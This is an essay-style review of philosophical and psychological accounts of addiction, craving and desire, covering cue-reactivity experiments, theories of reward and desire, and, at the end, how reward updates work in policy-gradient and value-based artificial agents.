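Some economists and psychologists treat addiction as ordinary choice by people with unusual desires or false beliefs. On one version, the addict cares far more about today than about next year, so she keeps putting off the misery of withdrawal. On another, she didn't realise how addictive the drug was, or she ignores what today's dose will do to her future. Holton and Berridge agree that ignorance helps people become addicted, but they argue that on either version someone who has been through withdrawal should be the least likely person to start again, because the misery is behind her and she knows from experience what addiction is like. Yet she is much more likely to take drugs than someone who never started, and the relapse is typically triggered by a cue she associates with her past drug use.

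The comparison isn't entirely fair because, as Holton and Berridge suspect, some people's brains may have been vulnerable to addiction from the start, and that vulnerability could also make them relapse. The role of cues is better evidence. A former addict learns nothing new about withdrawal or her health from seeing a familiar street corner, though she may learn that the drug is available.

The evidence that people crave drugs without expecting pleasure comes mostly from addicts' testimony. In several studies that Holton and Berridge cite, people's ratings of cocaine and other drugs confirmed that wanting and liking can differ. Raising dopamine doesn't increase people's ratings of pleasure, and patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, find sugar as pleasant as other people do. But these findings are about the pleasure people receive, and someone who gets little pleasure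 from a drug may still expect more next time.

The cocaine users who search the floor for white specks may not want the specks themselves, because a user who picks up a sugar grain may think it could be cocaine. One of the reports Holton and Berridge cite is a study of this searching in relation to the paranoia that cocaine causes. The evidence that users want the specks themselves would be clearer if they kept collecting grains they knew were sugar. Some smokers prefer puffing on nicotine-free cigarettes to receiving intravenous nicotine, which suggests that they have come to want smoking itself, although they may also enjoy it.

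Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and doctors treat it with drugs that make up for the lost dopamine. Some patients on these drugs develop behaviour that resembles addiction, such as compulsive gambling. This suggests that dopamine can produce compulsive motivation in people as well as in rats, but it doesn't show how. The drugs might directly make a patient want to gamble, or they might make him expect more from each bet. Finding out would require asking patients what they expected when they placed their bets.

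Even good reports of craving would be imperfect evidence about "wanting" in Berridge's sense. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* defines craving as a strong feeling of desire that may accompany intense "wanting", so a cue could draw someone towards a drug without her feeling any craving. The review still argues, against critics who doubt it, that craving is important in addiction.

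### Working for a reward that has lost its value

Laboratory experiments rely less on memory. Most use Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, which resembles Wyvell and Berridge's test of rats with a sugar cue. In the human version, people learn, for example, that one key earns cigarettes and another earns chocolate. They also learn which cues go with each reward, or they see pictures whose meaning is already obvious. In the test, a cue appears before each choice, and people don't find out what they have won until the end. A cue for cigarettes usually makes people choose the cigarette key more often.

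Hogarth, Field and Rose (2013) trained 80 smokers to earn points for tobacco or chocolate, then made tobacco less attractive by letting them smoke and showing them health warnings. Expecting alcohol stopped the smokers from taking tobacco's lower value into account when they chose without a cue, but tobacco cues still influenced them.

The method came from Hogarth and Chase (2011), who found that a tobacco cue increased choice of the tobacco key even after devaluation. According to *Triggering Avoidance*, Watson and colleagues (2014) similarly found that eating until they were full did not make people less responsive to food cues. The paper describes a similar result for unpleasant outcomes, regardless of how long people had trained, but notes that human studies of devaluation have had conflicting results.

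A newer study, *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer effects in individuals with binge eating*, indicates the rough size of the devaluation effect. When there was no cue, people who had eaten their fill of a very tasty food pressed the key for it 5.85 times per trial, compared with 8.29 times for a plainer food. About 41 per cent of their presses were therefore still for the tasty food. A cue for the tasty food raised its share of presses compared with a cue for no reward, and the effect of cues did not differ in people who binged.

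One natural explanation is that a cue can make people want something they no longer value. Many psychologists instead conclude that the cue brings the reward to mind, and the thought of the reward automatically triggers the response that used to produce it. This process requires no desire and would make the cue's effect much more like a habit. The belief account offers a third explanation, which has done better in experiments than supporters of the other two might have expected.

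### What the cue tells people

A participant who sees a picture of beer before choosing between a beer key and a chocolate key may reasonably take it as a sign that the beer key is now more likely to produce a reward. Seabrooke, Hogarth and Mitchell (2015), in *The propositional basis of cue-controlled reward seeking*, argue that cues work by changing beliefs about which key will work, rather than beliefs about how good beer is.

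Hogarth, Retzler and colleagues (2014) had tested the idea in three experiments, reported in *Extinction of cue-evoked drug-seeking relies on degrading hierarchical instrumental expectancies*. In the first, 33 smokers learned that some letters went with cigarettes and others with chocolate. Half the letters were then followed by nothing, and about 90 per cent of the smokers learned to predict "nothing" when they saw them. Yet these letters influenced which key the smokers pressed as much as the other letters did.

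In the second experiment, half of 40 social drinkers learned that pressing the beer key while a picture of beer was on the screen would earn nothing. All 40 then learned to use a new key for beer. The picture made the untrained half choose the new key more often, but it had no significant effect on the trained half. The trained half had apparently concluded that the new key wouldn't earn beer with the picture on the screen either, although they had never tried that combination.

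In the third experiment, fourteen drinkers read that the pictures did not indicate which key was more likely to be rewarded, and fifteen others were not told this. Nearly all of the uninstructed group said afterwards that each picture had made the matching key seem more likely to be rewarded, and the pictures strongly affected their choices. Five of the fourteen instructed drinkers still held some belief of this kind, and the pictures affected their choices too. The pictures had no significant effect on the nine who believed the instruction.

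Seabrooke and colleagues repeated this with 55 people. Their cues were the same pictures that had appeared as rewards in training, which should have made an automatic link easiest to detect. The instruction weakened the pictures' influence on choice but didn't remove it. However, it also didn't lower people's ratings of how far each picture signalled that its key would be rewarded. Among the 14 people with low ratings, a picture shifted choice by about 2 percentage points on average, which was not reliably different from zero.

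Their second experiment used a stronger instruction, telling half of the 40 students that the pictures showed which key would *not* be rewarded. A picture moved the other students' choices towards the matching key by about 34 percentage points, while it moved the instructed students' choices the opposite way by about 26 points. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. If the picture had also been triggering the old response automatically, the reversed effect should have been clearly weaker than the usual one. The results did not depend on whether the picture appeared for three seconds before the choice or only 0.3 seconds, although students could take their time once the choice appeared.

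These results are strong evidence against an automatic link, at least in this task, but weaker evidence about why people in the uninstructed groups chose as they did. Participants reported their beliefs after choosing, so some may have inferred those beliefs from their choices. The results for the unrewarded letters are also a little hard to explain by beliefs. Hogarth and colleagues say the smokers had learned only that a letter was no longer followed by cigarettes, not that pressing the cigarette key would fail when the letter was shown. That is possible, but someone who thinks a letter now signals nothing has little reason to conclude that it makes the cigarette key more likely to work.

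### Why would a worthless reward be worth a better chance?

Devaluation raises a more basic problem. Suppose a cue persuades a participant that the beer key's chance of delivering beer has risen from 5 in 10 to 8 in 10. If beer is worth 10 to her, the key's expected value rises from 5 to 8. If beer is worth only 1, it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and if beer is worth nothing, it stays at 0. So a participant who multiplies chance by value should respond much less to the cue after devaluation.

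Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that people add the two instead. Using the same numbers as scores, the cue raises the total by 3 for both valuable beer (from 15 to 18) and devalued beer (from 6 to 9), so devaluation doesn't change the cue's effect. This fits the data, but it is a strange way to choose, because a better chance of getting something worthless would still be a reason to try for it. An advocate of the direct account could say that the constant 3 is the strength of the "wanting" that the cue triggers. Belief is the better explanation here only because of the experiments with instructions.

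*Evidence of a Goal-Directed Process in Human Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (Seabrooke, Le Pelley and colleagues, 2017) reports later experiments that more carefully separated the chance of getting a reward from its value. In the first, people learned to earn points for crisps or popcorn, and the cues again influenced their choices even after a snack had been devalued. In the second, the cues signalled that both snacks were equally likely. This gave people no reason to think that one key would work better, and their choices followed the snacks' current value. In the third, when a cue signalled a devalued snack, people selectively avoided that snack, although an automatic link should have pushed them towards it.

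So when a cue gives no information about which action will be rewarded, it doesn't seem to make ordinary people pursue a snack they no longer want. But this doesn't explain why information about the chance of getting a devalued reward has so much influence. Perhaps few of the rewards were really worthless. A smoker who has just had a cigarette will probably want another one later, and he was earning points rather than a cigarette to smoke immediately.

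Hogarth and colleagues also warn against applying their results directly to addicts. Their participants were mostly light users who chose the drug less than half the time, which suggests they were fairly indifferent to it and probably not craving it. In rats, long exposure to drugs weakens the transfer in which a cue favours one particular reward, and behaviour may come to depend more on general motivation that cues excite. Nobody knew whether the training that worked on the drinkers would affect this general motivation. Incentive salience may be closer to it, since Berridge's theory is mainly about how strongly a cue attracts an animal, not how a person chooses between two keys.

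Hogarth, Lam-Cassettari and colleagues tested more severe users in *Intact goal-directed control in treatment-seeking drug users*. They used both devaluation and transfer tests and concluded that people in treatment could still choose according to their goals. This counts against the view that addiction replaces goals with habits, but it is compatible with either of the other accounts, because people with an intense intrinsic desire for a drug also pursue a goal.

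### Levy's shifting judgement

The philosopher Neil Levy gives beliefs a larger role than Holton and Berridge do. In *Addiction as a Disorder of Belief* (2014), he tries to explain why addicts who want to abstain seem to lose control of their drug use, even though they act for reasons when they get and take the drug. Levy argues that their judgement about what to do changes back and forth.

His explanation relies on the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and tries to reduce its prediction errors. An addict who has decided to abstain has a model of the world that reflects this judgement. When she meets a cue for the drug, her disordered dopamine system produces a signal that doesn't fit the model. One way to remove the mismatch is to revise the judgement, so that taking the drug now seems best. But the new judgement is unstable, and in another setting different signals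 push her back to the old one.

For the man outside the house where he used to buy cocaine, this would mean that he sincerely thinks at breakfast that he should never use it again. At the door he thinks that once more would be all right, and the next morning he is appalled. If asked then, he may say that he took a drug he judged to be worthless. On Levy's account, he is treating two judgements he made at different times as one. This explains both his planning and his sincerity without requiring him to act against what he thinks best at the time.

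Testing this requires reports of what addicts judge at the time they use. Holton and Berridge claim that addicts knowingly act against their own judgement, but they cite no study that recorded people's judgements as they used. If an addict said while preparing a dose that it would do her no good and that she ought to stop, that would be good evidence against Levy's view. He could reply that she was only repeating an earlier judgement she no longer held. But if he said this about every such report, no report could count against his view.

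A shift of judgement at the door would not show that belief came first, either. According to Holton and Berridge, cravings tend to crowd out other considerations, so the man's craving for cocaine could itself cause the shift by making reasons for taking it come to mind more easily than reasons against. A smoker on a long flight may crave a cigarette for hours without judging that she should light one, so craving can't consist in a change of judgement about what to do. Levy's proposal explains how people give in to cravings better than it explains what cravings are. As an explanation of giving in, it competes more with Holton and Berridge's views about self-control than with the claim that desires can form directly.

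### Pilots, anaesthetists and self-control

Airline pilots and anaesthetists who have been caught using drugs often have to pass frequent random tests to keep their jobs. Holton and Berridge report that they are remarkably good at giving up. The psychologist Gene Heyman concludes from national surveys that most other addicts stop too, by their mid-thirties and often with little help. William James quoted an alcoholic who claimed he would walk through cannon fire to reach a keg of rum. Holton and Berridge reply that real addicts go round the cannon or wait for a lull.

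This responsiveness seems to be a problem for the direct account. If beliefs about harm don't weaken the desire, it is puzzling that a belief about losing one's job is so effective. Holton and Berridge answer that the belief affects whether people use self-control. Resisting a craving takes self-control, which is tiring, so people use it only when they think it worthwhile. The pilot's belief that he will lose his job gives him a reason to resist, even if he wants the drug as much as before.

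They use this to explain why some incentives work better than others. A smoker who worries vaguely about her health can tell herself that quitting tomorrow will be just as good, so she has little reason to quit today. A pilot who knows that one positive test will end his career can't put it off in the same way. They suspect that a price rise works similarly, because although the addict can probably afford one more dose, she can't avoid noticing that it costs more. People also resist better if they form an intention in advance and don't reopen the question. As addicts approach thirty, their self-control has matured, their dopamine levels have been falling since their teens, and they often have families and careers to protect.

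Levy can explain the pilots too. The threat of dismissal may be strong enough to stop their judgement from shifting when they meet a cue. If Holton and Berridge are right, many pilots who abstain should report that they went on wanting the drug and had to hold themselves back. If the threat works by keeping their judgement steady, they may need much less effort. Pass rates on their tests can't distinguish the two explanations, and pilots are also an unusual group with a great deal to lose.

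Someone who appeals to both craving and self-control also risks explaining too much, because they can attribute every relapse to craving and every recovery to self-control. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure each of them separately from whether the person takes the drug. Holton and Berridge admit that they lack "even the beginnings of a real account" of how the two interact. But they argue that an addict who thinks she will give in sooner or later has little reason to make the effort to resist, so telling her that her behaviour is outside her control may make it harder for her to stop.

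## Whether the installed state is a desire, and what it is for

Holton and Berridge call the craving that a pilot resists a desire, and on the action-based definition they are right, since an addict will do whatever he believes will get him the drug. But that definition may count too many states as desires. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, cites Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. It seems wrong to say that Radioman wants the radios to be on, and an addict who craves a drug he neither enjoys nor thinks good is uncomfortably like him.

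### Desires that produce the signal

Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly instead define desire by its role in learning. On their theory, to desire something intrinsically is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward, which means that the brain's representation of it helps produce the signal that drives reward-based learning. In their example, retold by Pober, Juan is learning to dance. He steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, he wanted the smile, or perhaps the approval behind it. Radioman needn't want the radios on, because a tendency to turn on radios doesn't imply that his brain treats a playing radio as a reward.

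This reverses Holton and Berridge's order, in which the signal comes first and creates the desire. For Arpaly and Schroeder, the desire comes first and determines which events produce the signal. One consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is hard to accept: a creature that could neither move nor feel could still want sunny days, provided that it used them to learn in the right way.

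The two theories also disagree about addiction. According to Pober, Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish the reward the brain registers when something arrives from the reward it expects, and they identify desires with the first. They think addiction distorts only the second, so the brain keeps predicting more from the drug than the drug delivers. On their view, addicts don't act on an intrinsic desire when they take drugs, which makes them less responsible for doing so. So on the reward theory, Holton and Berridge's main example of a directly created desire is not an intrinsic desire. Pober adds that the evidence comes from Berridge and Robinson, who don't think these brain structures compute expected and received reward at all.

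Pober would identify desires with expected reward instead. He imagines Marge, who finds the thought of eating frogs' legs disgusting, tries some out of politeness and loves them. If desire depends on what she finds rewarding when she gets it, she seems to have wanted frogs' legs all along. It sounds more natural to say that she began to want them after the first bite, when her reward system started to predict reward from them. On this revision the addict does desire the drug, but the desire is a prediction of reward, so Pober's view is close to Redish's model of addiction.

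One can combine Schroeder's view with Holton and Berridge's, but only by using "desire" for two different states. Their creature registers how good each strawberry is for it, and Schroeder's desires could set the standard for what counts as good. A review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a model in which brain areas that monitor things like blood sugar and salt help to drive the dopamine signal, which then produces new standing desires. So an innate desire for the right level of blood sugar might drive the signal that makes a child want bread rolls.

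The reviewer objects that Schroeder has to treat the desire for a roll as merely instrumental, although a hungry child reaching for one surely doesn't want it only for the sake of blood sugar. Holton and Berridge's model would remove this difficulty, because the desire the signal creates doesn't depend on the desire that produced the signal.

Schroeder wouldn't call every such state an intrinsic desire. According to the review, he requires a representation that can keep producing reward signals without staying associated with anything else. In the strawberry model, the creature's setting for strawberries fails this requirement because it affects what the creature eats but not the A-signal. The lamp that Saunders and colleagues paired with dopamine stimulation came closer, since it began to activate the rats' dopamine neurons by itself, but the rats soon stopped responding to it when the laser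 no longer followed. It seems possible, then, for a signal to create a state that moves a creature to act but has no lasting role in producing the reward signals it learns from, which Holton and Berridge would call a desire but Schroeder would not.

### A goal that nobody chose

In *Liking versus Wanting*, Carruthers agrees with Holton and Berridge that the state can arise without any expectation of something good, but he classifies it as a goal or intention. Someone making an ordinary decision imagines the options, feels pleasure or displeasure at the thought of each, and settles on one. Carruthers thinks incentive salience skips these steps. The sight of a pipe, together with a value stored from past use, gives the addict the goal of taking the drug before he has considered whether it would be good.

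On this view, the addict's distress comes later, when something blocks his goal. A person who decides to open a window and finds it stuck will be annoyed, although her intention to open it wasn't an emotion. Carruthers also considers whether the craving might be an emotional urge, like a hiker's urge to run from a black bear when she knows she should stand her ground. He rejects this because fear prompts running, while the addict will do whatever gets him the drug. Revenge is a closer comparison, since anger can leave someone with a goal that lasts for years, but a vengeful person usually sees something good in the harm she plans.

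Carruthers cites an experiment by Lau and Passingham (2007) to show that goals can arise without any thought of their value. Participants judged either a word's meaning or its number of syllables, depending on whether they saw a square or a diamond. Just before showing that shape, the experimenters flashed a smaller one. When the smaller shape was invisible and was the one for the other task, people were slower, made more mistakes, and had more activity in brain areas involved in that other task. A visible shape for the other task had no such effect. Carruthers infers that the hidden shape activated the goal of doing the other task. But the participants had already agreed to do both tasks, so the shape may only have selected between goals they had adopted for ordinary reasons. Carruthers admits that the experiment is remote from addiction.

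Some older reports about patients with electrodes near the striatum are more relevant. The patients could press a button to stimulate their own brains, and they did so almost continually, sometimes doing nothing else. Researchers first thought they had discovered a pleasure centre. According to the later reviews that Carruthers follows, the patients showed little enjoyment and mainly felt an urge to press the button again.

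Cravings show why the difference between goals and intentions matters, though Carruthers thinks it is slight and perhaps only verbal. Someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it. She can want to be in Leeds on Friday and also want to be in Rome then, but intending both would be a mistake. A smoker on a long flight craves a cigarette but doesn't intend to smoke one on board, and she may firmly intend not to.

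Holton and Berridge's view that craving lies between desire and intention fits her better. Carruthers could keep most of his account by saying that she has a goal but no intention, but he would then have to stop treating "goal" and "intention" as near synonyms.

### Whether a desire must make its object look good

Carruthers has a further reason for not calling the state a desire. In *Pleasure and Desire*, an essay on his 2025 book, he argues that a desire represents an action or outcome, with pleasure built into the representation. He thinks pleasure represents how good something is for the creature, so a desire can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can. On his view, only intentions and the automatic urges to act that accompany feelings have the direction of fit that philosophers usually attribute to desires. If he is right, a craving with no pleasure in the thought of its object isn't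 a desire in this sense.

Many philosophers have held a similar view that isn't tied to pleasure, the "guise of the good" thesis, on which nobody can desire a thing without seeing some good in it. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) count both this thesis and its rival, that desire is just a motivation to act, among the dogmas that philosophers of desire often take for granted. Dennis Stampe's version of the thesis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, concerns how things seem. He holds that I can consistently say I believe something is good although it doesn't seem good to me, but not that I want something that doesn't seem good to me in any way.

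Rats are a difficult case for this thesis because they plainly want to get away from cats but seem to have no concept of goodness. On Carruthers's view, however, a pleasant taste can represent goodness even if the rat lacks the concept.

Holton and Berridge's addicts who see nothing good in their drug are a harder case. Stampe could reply that cocaine still looks good to such an addict even though he believes it is worthless, just as an optical illusion persists after we know it is an illusion. If "looks good" means only that the drug attracts him, the thesis is true of every craving and gives no reason to deny that any craving is a desire. If it means that he anticipates pleasure or sees some advantage in the drug, his testimony is evidence that the thesis is false, or at least that people can have strong motivations that are not desires in Stampe's sense.

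Less extreme cases also give reason to doubt that desire must involve pleasure. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, writing online as paul dfr, remarks that he feels least when he thinks about some of the things he cares about most, such as having a room to sleep in. He might even feel bad at the thought of keeping a commitment he values, because it means missing something he was looking forward to.

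Whether to call the addict's state a desire is then partly a choice of definition. But however we define desire, the addict behaves differently from Radioman. The addict plans, changes his methods when they fail, and stops looking once he has the drug, while Radioman, as Quinn describes him, only tends to turn on radios he comes across. If Radioman also bought batteries and repaired broken radios, it would be much more natural to say that he wanted them on, even if he saw no good in it.

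### Acting against one's better judgement

Carruthers offers a milder example than addiction. He often breaks up a day of writing with a few games of solitaire, and at some point decides that this round will be the last. If he doesn't win it, he often finds himself playing another, even though he is fully aware of his decision. He is no longer enjoying the game and may be bored with it. He doesn't expect to enjoy another round or even winning, and going back to work doesn't seem unpleasant. He concludes that at some level he must want to win.

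Carruthers's card playing on the computer might just be a habit. He argues that habits are easy to stop once noticed, yet he notices what he is doing and keeps playing. But starting a new game takes almost no effort, and he reports no distress that would suggest a thwarted goal. A better test would be to block his usual action. If the computer crashed and he fetched a pack of cards, that would show he wanted to play or to win. If he simply went back to work, the screen had probably triggered a routine.

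Suppose the player would fetch the cards. On Carruthers's own account, his goal of winning then conflicts with his intention to work. Holton and Berridge can say that he has a weak craving, which leads to another game because he doesn't think stopping himself is worth the effort. On the reward theory, he wants to win if a win still produces a learning signal, and his boredom doesn't settle whether it does. A defender of the guise of the good has more trouble with this case, since Carruthers denies that either playing or winning strikes the player as good.

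Philosophers call this akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. If all motivation came from such judgements, akrasia would be hard to explain, and we would have to suppose that the player briefly changed his mind, as Levy supposes about addicts. The direct account has a simple explanation, which is that the strength of the player's desire depends on past signals while his judgement depends on the reasons he considers. The two can therefore disagree, and he can act on the desire against his judgement without either being muddled.

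Dill and Holton distinguish conflicts with incentive salience that arise while a person deliberates, forms an intention, or carries it out, and self-control can fail at any of these stages. The solitaire player judges that he should work and decides to, but doesn't carry out his decision. The man outside the house where he used to buy cocaine might fail earlier. His craving might bias his thinking until going in seems reasonable, which is Levy's case, or he might judge that he should walk on but not decide to. Dill and Holton apply the same model to addiction and ordinary temptation.

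A gambler and a cocaine user can both be akratic, meaning that they act against their own better judgment. Holton and Berridge treat this as a separate fault from the malfunction that makes the cocaine user's desire itself irrational.

However, akrasia doesn't settle the choice between the direct account and the belief account, because a crude prediction of reward could also move someone to act against his judgement. If Levy is wrong about akrasia, it does show that a person's considered beliefs about what is good don't control everything that motivates him.

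### The drug, the cue or the reward

The same history can be consistent with several answers about what a person wants. Each time the man used cocaine, he held the pipe, the drug entered his body, and his dopamine surged, perhaps with some pleasure. He might now want the drug, the ritual with the pipe, or the reward, meaning either the pleasure or the dopamine signal itself. All three were present every time, so nothing in the history favours one over the others.

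In Holton and Berridge's model, the signal carries no information about its cause, so it doesn't help determine what the desire is for. A stored value of 6 may be the strength of a desire, but it doesn't specify the desire's object either. The consumption system attaches the signal to whatever it recognises, which might be strawberries, sweet things, or red things. The same problem arises with pigeons that peck a lit disc as though eating it, and with artificial agents that pursue a proxy.

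The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a way to make the question precise, which is to treat a desire as being for whatever would satisfy it. If Nora wants tea, one can ask whether having a cup would satisfy her or only drinking it, and whether it has to be soon. But something can stop a person's pursuit without satisfying the desire. A strong sedative would end the man's search for cocaine, and nobody would conclude that he had wanted a sedative. It is better to separate the possible objects of his desire and see which one he pursues when he knows the facts.

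| What he knows is on offer | He wants the drug | He wants the ritual with the pipe | He wants the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug, in an unfamiliar form and place | Takes it | Leaves it | Takes it if he expects the usual reward |
| The old pipe, filled with something inert | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it |
| The drug, after a medicine that blocks its reward | Takes it | Leaves it unless he can use the pipe | Leaves it |
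| A device that gives the reward without the drug | Leaves it | Leaves it | Uses it |

The existing evidence suggests that people differ in what they want. An addict who will snort a drug when he can't inject it seems to want the drug and not the ritual. The smokers who prefer nicotine-free cigarettes to intravenous nicotine seem to want something about smoking. Some people may want both, and in others there may be no fact about which they want until they first encounter one without the other.

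The last row of the table is informative only before the man first uses the device. At that point he has only learned what it does, and this belief gives him a reason to try it if he already wants the reward, but not if he wants cocaine for its own sake. If he tries it once and then can't leave it alone, both accounts can explain why. On the direct account, the device produced a strong signal while he was using it, and the signal gave him a new desire to use it. The patients who kept pressing their buttons are therefore no evidence that people want brain stimulation before they have had any.

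On the reward theory, a person wants whatever his brain must represent to produce the learning signal, so the signal is another kind of evidence about what he wants. Suppose Juan's partner smiles again, but this time Juan knows the smile is mocking. If his brain still produces the signal, he wanted the smile itself. If it doesn't, he wanted approval, and the smile mattered only as an instance of it.

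### Signals as evidence

Perhaps the person wants none of these three things. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) begins with "the puzzle of reward." In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, reward is both the signal that updates the learner's stored values and what the learner tries to maximize. In people, these two roles seem to call for different things, because a signal that updates values should be simple and innate, but what people ultimately aim at often isn't.

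One response, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, identifies reward with the innate signals that food, sex and bodily harm produce. This suits the first job, but it implies that people pursue science and love only as a means to such signals, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. He observes that we treat such behaviour as pathological, as when someone compulsively scrolls through bad news on a phone, and that we can resist it when we reflect.

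The alternative is to identify reward with achieving goals that people have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This suits the second job, but it leaves the goals themselves unexplained. If people acquire goals by learning, the learning needs a target, and on this view the target is those same goals. The view also gives a proof of Goldbach's conjecture the same role in the mind as calories, which is odd.

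De Font-Reaulx suggests that a reward signal is evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, and that the mind tries to obtain basic value, not the signal. He compares this to vision. The brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. Similarly, on his view, stored values are estimates of basic value, and reward signals improve them.

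In his formal version, the learner doesn't know how much basic value each outcome has. It holds several hypotheses about this, updates their probabilities after each signal, and averages over them:

estimated value = sum of (probability of each hypothesis × value of the outcome if that hypothesis is true)

Some invented numbers show what this allows. Suppose a man gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that a drug is worth 10, and 0.8 to the hypothesis that it is worth nothing. His estimate is 0.2 × 10 = 2. He takes a dose and his brain produces a strong signal. He assumes that a valuable thing produces a strong signal 80 per cent of the time and a worthless one 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the drug is valuable is:

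(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

His estimate rises to 5, and after a second strong signal it rises to 8. Then he learns that this drug acts directly on the brain and produces a strong signal whether it is valuable or not. The two signals are therefore no evidence of its value, and his estimate goes back to 2 without another dose. Holton and Berridge's creature can't do this, because only another sample can change its setting.

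So evidentialism puts something like a belief back between the signal and the motivation. The stored value is an estimate that can be accurate or inaccurate, and other information can correct it. De Font-Reaulx, for example, wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. This view is close to the belief account, but the estimate is of basic value rather than reward. It is incompatible with the direct account, because de Font-Reaulx denies that anything is simply of terminal or instrumental value and says that every motivational state tracks expected basic value.

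De Font-Reaulx's main difficulty is the addict who knows that the drug misleads him and still craves it. He compares an artificial reward signal to an optical illusion, which we can disregard once we know its source. But when two equal lines look unequal, they still look that way to people who have measured them and judge them equal. If stored values are like judgements, the addict's craving should fade when he learns how the drug works. If they are like appearances, the craving can persist, but then learning that the signal misleads may do little to weaken it. Evidentialism explains how a good reasoner could discount a misleading signal, but that doesn't explain what people actually do.

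De Font-Reaulx also shows that ordinary temporal difference learning can arrive at the right values without Bayesian reasoning, but only if the signals are correct on average. If an agent's basic value lies in healthy eating but its signals respond to sugar, its estimates don't converge on the true values. A simple learner like this would go on wanting sugar, much as Holton and Berridge's creature goes on wanting the drug, but unlike that creature, it would be making a mistake about value.

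It is also unclear what would make an estimate of basic value accurate. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and he doesn't claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. He imagines Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible, and whose behavior we can explain even if holiness doesn't exist. But cocaine can produce misleading evidence only if there is some fact for the user to be misled about. For Holton and Berridge, that fact could be what benefits the creature. De Font-Reaulx leaves the question open.

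An online essay has a similar thesis, that *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*. In response, a reader imagined a sadist who feels good when he hurts people but avoids doing it because he doesn't endorse it. If he aims at the signal, hurting people is one of his aims and others outweigh it. If the signal is evidence of what he values, he can conclude that the evidence is misleading. He would behave the same either way, but in the first case he should welcome a safe chance to indulge, and in the second he should see nothing to gain from it.

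In his online comment, de Font-Reaulx writes that an agent treating its signals as fallible evidence has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, because it may later find out that it was wrong about what was valuable. He adds that he could be persuaded that the distinction matters less than he thinks.

### Aims that learning cannot change

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada defends the standard view that an agent's aims are set by its reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each outcome. He imagines an agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which action leads to cheese. But if its stored values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. It also can't learn to prefer grapes, because learning means getting better at obtaining whatever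 the reward function rewards. Sripada argues that the reward function can't itself be learned, because it supplies the standard of success. He concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not truly morally responsible for the bad things it does.

One might let the agent learn its reward function too. Sripada replies that it would then need a higher-order function to score the candidate reward functions, and that higher-order function would be fixed. Another suggestion is that an agent could start with bad aims and correct them through experience, as a Bayesian reasoner can start with poor probability estimates and still reach the truth. Sripada thinks this comparison is mismatched. The reasoner's changing probabilities correspond to the agent's stored values, which also change. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy for judging those probabilities, and the evidence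 doesn't change that standard.

De Font-Reaulx agrees that the ultimate target stays the same, but he thinks the reward signal can misrepresent it. On Sripada's view, there is no further target for the reward function to misrepresent.

However, Sripada's claim allows more change than it seems to. He describes a fan of the Detroit Lions football team. Nobody is born with a reward function that includes the Lions. The fan starts with innate responses to athletic displays and to the company of his father and friends, and through these he becomes attached to the team, so that its successes come to produce reward signals themselves. Sripada explains that only the basis on which such attachments form is fixed. Schroeder might well say that the fan has acquired a new intrinsic desire, much as someone might come to want the Columbus Blue Jackets to win.

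In Holton and Berridge's model, the standard by which the creature scores its samples may be fixed, but its settings change, and they determine what it pursues. After three doses of the imaginary drug, the creature's mean was still 2, but its setting had risen to 32. Sripada treats stored values as predictions of future reward, so he could say that the creature pursues the drug because it has made a mistake. That is right if the 32 is a prediction. If the 32 is the strength of a desire, the creature has made no mistake about reward, and learning has given it an aim that its reward function doesn't support.

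## What a reward signal changes inside an artificial agent

Artificial agents are easier to study than rats in one respect. Nobody can look inside a rat and see whether a stored value is a prediction or the strength of a desire, but a programmer wrote the artificial agent's learning rule, so anyone who reads the program can see where the reward enters and which later calculations use it. These details differ between the four main designs.

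### Four designs

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for putting a can in the bin and nothing for leaving it on the floor.

In the simplest policy-gradient method, the robot stores no value for either action. Its policy is a neural network whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine how likely it is to choose each action given what its camera shows. After each action, the program changes every weight by this rule:

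weight change = step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The gradient measures how much a small increase in that weight would raise the log probability of the action the robot just took. The rule therefore makes rewarded actions more likely. In a task with many steps, the program uses the total reward that followed the action.

Suppose the policy has a single weight, w, and the robot bins the can with probability 1 / (1 + e^−w). If w starts at 0, the probability starts at 0.5. The gradient for binning is 1 minus the probability, so with a step size of 1, the first rewarded binning raises w by 0.5 and the probability to about 0.62. The second adds about 0.38 to w and raises the probability to 0.71. When the robot leaves the can, the reward is 0 and w stays the same.

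The reward is used only to change w, which measures how inclined the robot is to bin the can. The policy never receives the reward, and nothing in the robot represents how much reward binning will bring. As long as the rewards continue, w keeps rising in smaller and smaller steps, whereas a stored prediction of the reward for binning would settle at 1, the true amount.

Value-based learning works more like the rat with two levers. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) describes DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games as well as people do. DQN received the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score. It estimated the total reward that would follow each possible joystick move, and it corrected these estimates using temporal difference errors. It made the move with the highest estimate, so an estimate of expected reward did determine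 its choice.

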